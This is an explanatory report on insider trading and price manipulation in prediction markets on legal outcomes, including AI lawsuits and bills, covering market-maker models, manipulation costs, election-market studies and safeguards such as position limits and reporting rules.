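The justices have the clearest knowledge of a ruling but face weaker enforcement than their staff. At a House hearing earlier on the day Van Hollen questioned her, Kagan acknowledged that the justices' code has no enforcement system. She favours one run from within the judiciary, but the Court has not settled on a design. Clerks and other employees now have to sign non-disclosure agreements each term, according to Court Accountability, an advocacy group citing the *New York Times*.

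Congress has moved more slowly on laws than the Senate did on its own rule. Representative Ashley Hinson proposed a similar rule for the House in May (POGO, *Accountability Groups to Congress Ban Insider Trading on Prediction Markets*), and a House committee advanced a partial ban on 24 June (Roll Call, *House panel advances partial prediction market ban*, 2026). In early December, Tupikova reported that two House Democrats wanted to bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from prediction markets (*Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*, 2026). Their bill had no published number a month before the end of this Congress, so its chance of becoming law before then is close to zero.

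### The case for letting insiders trade

Some economists defend insider trading because it makes prices more accurate. A trader who knows the result buys until the price is close to correct, and everyone else can see that price for free. If insiders had moved the tariff price from 25% to 5% in November, its Brier score would have improved from 0.0625 to 0.0025. Importers deciding whether to sell their refund claims could have seen from the price that they were likely to win.

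This reasoning is stronger for court rulings than for most events, because the public usually learns nothing more between the oral argument and the ruling, so only insiders could add much information.

However, insiders who want to keep their profits have a reason not to move the price. Samuel and colleagues describe a standard result from economic models: a lone insider trades gradually and hides among other customers, so the price reflects the information slowly. When several insiders know the same secret, they compete to trade first and the price adjusts quickly. Van Dyke's alleged trades fit the first pattern better. Prosecutors say he spread them over a week, and his average price of about 8 cents was still far from the eventual result.

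An insider's trade can move the price of a thinly traded contract a long way but would barely affect the price of one worth billions. Most contracts on AI law are thinly traded, so an insider could make them much more accurate but would also be easier to notice.

### Why honest traders leave

Most exchanges rely on market makers, traders who offer to buy and sell at any time and earn the gap between their buying and selling prices. Insiders make this business unprofitable for market makers unless they widen the gap.

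Suppose a contract on a court ruling has an even chance of paying $1, and 100 people each trade one contract with a market maker. Ten are insiders who know the result. Of the other 90, half buy and half sell. If the market maker sells at 50.5 cents and buys at 49.5 cents, it earns an average of half a cent from each of the 90, or 45 cents in total. It loses 49.5 cents to each insider, or $4.95 in total.

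To break even, the market maker has to sell at 55 cents and buy at 45 cents. It then earns an average of 5 cents from each of the 90 ordinary traders and loses 45 cents to each of the ten insiders, so its gains and losses are both $4.50. The ordinary traders in effect pay the insiders' winnings.

| Insiders among 100 traders | Market maker sells at | Market maker buys at | Average cost to each ordinary trader |
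|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 cents | 50 cents | 0 |
| 2 | 51 cents | 49 cents | 1 cent |
| 10 | 55 cents | 45 cents | 5 cents |
| 20 | 60 cents | 40 cents | 10 cents |

The gap can then drive out ordinary traders, which widens it further. If half of the 90 ordinary traders decide that 5 cents is too much and leave, ten of the remaining 55 traders are insiders, and the market maker has to sell at 59 cents and buy at 41. A lawyer who has studied the case and puts the chance at 57% would have bought at 50.5 cents but won't buy at 59, so the price doesn't reflect the lawyer's research.

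This is a simplified version of a model that Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom published in 1985, which also supports part of the case for letting insiders trade. A market maker who knows that one trader in ten is an insider will raise its estimate after every purchase and lower it after every sale. If the answer is yes, purchases will on average outnumber sales by ten after 100 trades, and that lead moves the estimate from 50% to about 88%. Insiders therefore make the price of this contract more accurate, but the damage comes when ordinary traders stop using the exchange for the next contract.

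Which effect is larger depends on how many people would otherwise trade. The studies of political markets discussed earlier suggest that a market needs some minimum amount of trading to be accurate, and that more trading adds little. A contract like the one on tariffs could probably lose some ordinary traders without becoming much less accurate. A contract on one AI lawsuit may already be near the minimum, and could lose its only market maker.

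Kalshi and Polymarket seem to accept the argument. In comments to the CFTC that Samuel and colleagues quote, they warned that uninformed traders widen the gap between their buying and selling prices, or withdraw, when they believe insiders are profiting at their expense. Both companies have an interest in appearing strict while Congress considers new laws, but the warning also fits their commercial interest in keeping customers.

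### Paying for leaks and shaping events

Insider trading can also harm the institution the information came from, even when it makes prices more accurate. Justices circulate drafts and sometimes change their votes before a ruling, which is easier if nobody outside knows the first vote. A heavily traded contract lets any clerk, printer or spouse who sees a draft profit from it without having to find a buyer for the information. The CFTC raised a similar concern about military secrets when it proposed its 2026 rule on permitted contracts.

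Leaked votes would not always improve the forecast either. If a clerk bets on the first vote and a justice then switches sides, the bet will have moved the price in the wrong direction. Traders who suspect leaks may also mistake ordinary price movements for inside information. Anyone who took the tariff market's unexplained rise in early January for a leak and traded on it would have lost money.

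Agencies would have a similar problem with companies. A developer that expects its confidential answers to the FTC or the European Commission to influence a public market price has a reason to say less, and regulators would then decide with less information.

Samuel and colleagues also discuss people who can affect the outcome they bet on. A judge is unlikely to change the winner of a major case for a few thousand dollars, but many event contracts depend on small choices, such as a release date, the length of an opinion or a word in a speech. Suppose an agency official spends $2,000 on 20,000 contracts that pay $1 each if the agency sues a company by 31 December. Filing on 31 December instead of 2 January would earn the official $18,000, and few people would question the timing.

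The argument from accuracy fails here. The official's purchases would push the price up and the event would then occur, so the contract would get a good Brier score. But the price would be accurate because the official caused the event, and the agency's decision would be worse. Traders can also distort prices without influencing the event, by trading to mislead others.

### Screening and limits

Exchanges can stop some insiders before they trade. Kalshi began screening out candidates, elected officials, athletes and referees from related contracts in March 2026, and in June it announced employment checks for some contracts. Major League Baseball has an agreement to share information with the CFTC for surveillance. The courts could give exchanges a confidential list of clerks and other staff to block from legal contracts, and AI developers could give them the names of employees who handle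 lawsuits and regulators. Friends and relatives of the people listed could still trade.

Position limits reduce the potential reward for everyone, including an insider's friends. If nobody can put more than $10,000 into a contract trading at 25 cents, an insider can gain at most $30,000. According to Samuel and colleagues, the legal scholar Andrew Verstein treats such limits and insider trading laws as substitutes, since both reduce what informed traders take from everyone else.

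A low limit also discourages honest research. A $10,000 position bought at 25 cents pays $40,000 if it wins, and that $30,000 gain would not cover the cost for a law firm that spends $50,000 analysing a case. The limit would also prevent a developer from insuring itself adequately against a new law, since a $40,000 payout would offset little of a $20 million loss.

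## Can forecasts and markets on legal outcomes be manipulated?

People without inside information can also distort a market on a legal outcome, or cheat those who trade in it. They can trade to move the price, act to change the outcome they have bet on, or exploit the resolution criteria. Heavy trading protects against price manipulation but makes changing the outcome more profitable, because there is more money to win.

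### What it costs to move a price

The cost is easiest to calculate on an exchange with an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade and raises the price as people buy. Robin Hanson, who proposed futarchy, also devised a widely used formula for such programs, the logarithmic market scoring rule. If traders have bought y "yes" contracts and n "no" contracts, the price of a "yes" is

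p = e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The larger b is, the less each trade moves the price. Buying enough contracts to raise the price from p₀ to p₁ costs

b × ln((1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁))

With b = 1,000, moving a contract from 40% to 60% costs 1,000 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about $405. The manipulator gets 811 contracts, each paying $1 if the event happens. If 40% was the right probability, the contracts are worth $324 on average, so the manipulator loses about $81 on average.

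| Price moved from 40% to | Money needed | Expected loss if 40% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | $87 | $5 |
| 50% | $182 | $20 |
| 60% | $405 | $81 |
| 80% | $1,099 | $382 |

Moving a market price slightly is very cheap, and it can matter when a decision depends on a threshold. The developer in the earlier example should prepare for a law only if its chance of taking effect is above 20%. A manipulator would need $63 to move the price from 18% to 23% and would expect to lose about $7.

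The price stays at the new level only if other traders don't push it back. If they sell until it is back at 40%, the manipulator has to buy again to raise it and can expect to lose another $81 to the traders who corrected the price.

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which are lists of the prices at which traders have offered to buy and sell. Depth, the number of contracts on offer near the current price, has the same effect as b. If traders are offering 811 contracts between 40 and 60 cents, at an average of 50, it again takes about $405 to reach 60 cents. With 100 times as many on offer, it takes about $40,500, and the expected loss is $8,100. Unlike the program, traders can withdraw their offers, so the depth may disappear when someone starts buying.

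### Manipulation in the laboratory

Hanson, Oprea and Porter published an early laboratory test of market manipulation in 2006. Volunteers traded an asset that could have one of three values. Half of them knew one value it would not have, and the other half knew the other wrong value, so together they had enough information to work out the true value. In some sessions, the experimenters paid some traders extra if the price was higher. These traders bid more, but prices were no less accurate, because the others adjusted the prices at which they were willing to trade.

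In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues had observers estimate an asset's value from market prices alone. Some traders had a stake in what the observers concluded and tried to mislead them, but the observers' forecasts were no worse than in markets without such traders.

In theory, manipulators might even make a market more accurate. *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) presents a model in which informed traders profit from a manipulator's losses, which gives more people a reason to become informed. The result depends on those people having enough money and finding the profit worth their time. A lawyer will not spend a day reading the filings in an AI copyright case for an expected profit of $81.

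Manipulators can also do harm without moving the price. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2021), people playing managers relied too little on market prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### Manipulation in election markets

Most of the evidence from outside the laboratory comes from elections. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) covers three markets. On one of them, the exchange TradeSports, a single trader sold so many contracts on George W. Bush's re-election in October 2004 that the price fell from 54% to 10% in about three minutes. It returned to near its old level within a few more minutes. An earlier drop of 13 points lasted less than an hour.

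The October trader may still have succeeded if the aim was publicity. The attack cost about $20,000 and received wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000.

New York had a large election betting market from 1880 to 1944, in which party officials openly bet on their own candidates. Rhode and Strumpf found 19 occasions when newspapers reported accusations that someone had bet to distort the odds. In presidential races, the odds on the Democrat jumped about 12 points around the time of an alleged Democratic attempt and fell back sharply two days later. With state and city races included, the odds were still above their earlier range after five days. Some of these accusations may have been false, and real news could have moved the odds.

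The third market avoids that problem because one of the researchers manipulated it himself. In 2000 he made 11 rounds of trades on the presidential election in the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small university-run exchange. He used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to back, so the trades carried no information. He traded $3,116, about 2% of the total volume. Half of the effect on prices disappeared within two hours, and all of it within twelve.

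A trader with much more money did better in 2012. Rothschild and Sethi (2015), in *Wishful Thinking, Manipulation, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, examined nearly 300,000 transactions on the exchange Intrade. One account placed about a third of the money bet on Mitt Romney in the last two weeks and lost almost $7 million. On election day, the trader's large standing orders kept Barack Obama's price from rising above about 70%, while the price on a rival exchange, Betfair, moved freely. Holding the price down for 90 minutes that evening required over $375,000. When the trader stopped at about 9 p.m., as polls closed in the last swing state, Obama's price quickly rose to Betfair's level.

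Rothschild and Sethi think the trader most likely wanted to make Romney look stronger and keep up donations, morale and turnout, but they can't rule out that the trader believed Romney would win. Other traders had trouble correcting the price because breaking through the orders would have taken more than $100,000, and nobody could transfer new money to Intrade at short notice.

### Why some price shocks last

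Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, ran a much larger experiment. Between December 2023 and April 2024 they selected 817 markets on Manifold and randomly pushed the price up by 5 percentage points, pushed it down by 5, or left it alone. This created a 10-point gap between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

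| Market | Size of the push | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| TradeSports, September 2004 | 13 points | Less than an hour |
| TradeSports, October 2004 | 44 points | Minutes |
| Iowa, 2000 | About 2.5 points in the contract on the winner | Half gone in 2 hours, all in 12 |
| Intrade, 2012 | Held Obama's price near 70% | Until the trader stopped |
| Manifold, 2023–2024 | 5 points | More than half left after 60 days |

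The size of the push probably explains part of the difference. A fall of 44 points with no news looks like a mistake or an attack, and traders rush to profit from it. A change of 5 points could easily reflect another trader's information, so people may leave it alone or even change their own estimates. In Rasooly and Rozzi's model, the effect of a push lasts longer when traders learn from the price.

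The elections also had many more traders, and polls gave those traders independent evidence of what the price should be. The average Manifold market had 27 traders at the time of the experiment. In markets with at least the median number of traders, 33% of the push had disappeared after a week, compared with 17% in the others. Where the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question, 47% had disappeared, compared with 23% elsewhere, although this difference could be due to chance.

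Another reason is that the older studies could easily have missed a small lasting effect, because eleven rounds of trades in one election are too few to distinguish a leftover distortion of one or two points from ordinary price changes. A sample of 817 randomised markets is large enough to detect a distortion of that size.

Manifold's play money doesn't seem to explain the result. Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with pushes of 4 points that cost $15.72 on average. The gap shrank but was still there six days later.

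However, the main experiment left out any market that would have cost more than about $2 to move by 5 points, so its results may not apply to a contract like the one on tariffs. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect, but have not tested, that a price change of the same size would last longer in a very large market, because it would cost more to undo and would look more like a response to real information.

Contracts on AI law are much closer to the Manifold sample, since few people trade them and no regular polls exist to show that a price is wrong. The effect of a small manipulation could probably last for weeks. It would do little harm to average accuracy, since a price that is 3 percentage points off raises the expected Brier score by only 0.0009, but it could affect a decision if the price is near the threshold for acting.

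Crowd forecasts are cheaper to distort than market prices because a dishonest forecaster doesn't have to risk any money. Suppose 12 people give a bill a 20% chance of passing, and a thirteenth says 99% to make it look more likely to pass. The average rises to 26%, but the median stays at 20%. Moving the median would take at least seven dishonest forecasts out of 13, though one person could submit them all from separate accounts.

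### Who would pay to move legal odds?

A lobbyist might want a bill to look certain to pass, so that opponents give up or try to negotiate, or certain to fail, so that donors stop funding the campaign for it. A litigant might want its case to look strong to investors and lenders, or to push the other side towards a settlement. A settlement is probably the hardest of these to influence, because the other side's lawyers know the case better than most traders do.

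The tariff case gave some investors a direct financial motive to manipulate the odds. A hedge fund buying refund claims on $100 million of tariffs would save $1 million for each cent on the dollar that the price fell. Raising the odds of a government win might have led importers to sell for less. But claim prices had barely changed when the odds moved after the oral argument, which suggests that sellers paid limited attention to the odds.

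There appears to be no published study or enforcement case showing that someone moved the odds on a court case, regulation or bill to mislead others. An attempt might look like the unexplained swing in the tariff market's price in early January 2026, but rumours or a few large honest bets could have had the same effect, and public prices don't show who was buying or why.

Litigants and lobbyists also have cheaper ways to influence forecasts. They can give confident interviews, commission favourable legal opinions or post comments where traders will read them. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that comments might move prices too, but nobody seems to have measured this for legal questions.

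### Changing the outcome

Some legal outcomes depend on one person, who could change a decision to win a bet. Others need many people to agree.

| Outcome | What one person can do |
|---|---|
| Someone files a lawsuit by a certain date | Anyone can file one for a few hundred dollars, even if it has no merit |
| A case settles by a certain date | Either party can refuse, or make a deal likelier by accepting worse terms |
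| A governor signs or vetoes a bill | The governor decides, though legislators may override a veto |
| An agency announces an action by a certain date | The head of the agency can usually choose the date |
| An agency issues a final rule | The head can stop or delay it but usually can't skip the required steps |
| A federal civil jury reaches a verdict | One juror can usually block a verdict but can't deliver one alone |
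| The Supreme Court reverses a decision | One justice can decide the case only if the others are evenly split |
| Congress passes a law | One member can almost never decide it, except in a very close vote |

It is generally easier to stop something from happening by a deadline than to make it happen. Contracts with short deadlines are therefore especially exposed to manipulation by someone who has bet on "no" and can cause a delay.

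Few officials would reverse a major decision to win a bet, so the greater risk is in small choices of timing, like the official's filing date in the earlier example.

The size of the market limits how much a trader can win. With the automated market maker above, someone who could guarantee a "yes" on a contract trading at 40% would win at most $916, however much they bought. With b at 100,000, they could win up to about $91,600. Thin markets on AI law therefore offer little reward for changing the outcome, though they are easy to use to mislead people.

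In March 2026 the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and its staff said that events controlled by one person or a few people are particularly open to manipulation, according to Dechert's *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts* (2026). The CFTC's June proposal on permitted contracts favoured bets on combined sports results, such as a final score, over bets on one person's actions (Cahill's *CFTC Event Contract Proposal Outlines the Way Ahead for Prediction Markets* (2026)).

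Applying the same preference strictly to legal contracts would exclude many contracts on vetoes, settlements and enforcement decisions, because one person can swing the result. These are some of the outcomes that AI developers most need to forecast.

Lawyers have raised a similar concern about Kalshi's contracts on clinical drug trials, where many people have inside knowledge and betting could compromise the trials (Law360's *'A Moral Hazard'*). Regulators use trial results to decide whether to approve drugs, so interference with a trial could also distort that decision.

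### Exploiting the rules

A trader can also profit by reading the resolution criteria more carefully than others do, without moving the price or changing the event. This is legitimate, but it means the price may not measure what the market's headline suggests.

The Iowa market's contract on the winner of the 2000 presidential election paid out on the popular vote, which Al Gore won, not the Electoral College, which made George W. Bush president. When television networks declared Bush the winner at 1:20 a.m. Iowa time on election night, his contract rose to nearly $1, though he was already slightly behind in the exchange's separate market on vote shares. By about 4:20 a.m. the official count also showed him behind. Until the price fully corrected later that day, traders who knew the rules could buy Gore contracts for far less than the $1 each would pay out.

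Traders can also fight over how a contract is resolved. In March 2025, a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April paid out as "yes", although the two governments had not signed one. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, and some traders accused one large holder of swinging the vote. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations but refused to give refunds.

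Many legal contracts leave similar room for argument. Kalshi's contract on *Musk v. OpenAI* could have paid "yes" without a verdict for Musk, and the exchanges' rules on the tariff case did not clearly cover a split ruling. On Manifold, the user who writes a question usually decides how it resolves. A creator who has bet on the question or sympathises with one side could interpret an unclear ruling in their own favour.

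The best protection is to write down, before trading begins, how the question will resolve in awkward cases such as a settlement, a partial win, a procedural ruling or a missed deadline. It also helps to have someone with no money at stake decide how the question resolves.

### Safeguards and their limits

A position limit makes it harder for one rich trader to hold a price in place. Under the Iowa market's $500 limit, the Romney trader would have needed nearly 14,000 accounts to lose $7 million. But the limit would also have restricted anyone trying to correct the price, and breaking through the $100,000 barrier on Intrade would have taken more than 200 people staking the maximum.

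US rules also require exchanges to monitor trading for manipulation in real time and to list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to it (Katten's *Game Plan or Game Changer*). In November 2026 the CFTC approved new reporting requirements for event contracts that traders pay for in full up front (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). Exchanges will have to collect data on traders' identities, and the new reporting starts on 29 January 2027 (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026). This should help regulators notice when one person controls several accounts. It will be less useful for showing why someone traded, since a manipulator and an honest but mistaken trader can place the same orders.

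People who rely on a price can protect themselves by averaging it over time. The October 2004 attack on TradeSports would have changed a 24-hour average by about a tenth of a point. But averaging works poorly against small pushes that last. In the Manifold experiment, even a 30-day average would have kept more than two thirds of the distortion. Averaging also delays the response to real news. If a contract stands at 36% for six days and falls to 25% on the seventh because of an oral argument, the seven-day average is still about 34%.

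A sponsor who wants a reliable price can also pay to make the market deeper. With an automated market maker that starts at 50%, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln 2, which is $693 when b is 1,000 and about $69,300 when b is 100,000. The larger subsidy would raise a manipulator's expected loss from moving a 40% price to 60% from $81 to $8,100. Informed traders could also earn more, as could anyone able to change the outcome.

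Comparing prices across exchanges would have exposed the Intrade trader, because Obama's price there was 5 to 10 points below Betfair's for months. A gap between exchanges is a good reason to check the rules of both contracts and look at who has been trading. It does not prove manipulation, since the study of the 2024 election found that prices for the same outcome often differed anyway. Many AI lawsuits and bills have only one market, or none, so this comparison is often impossible.
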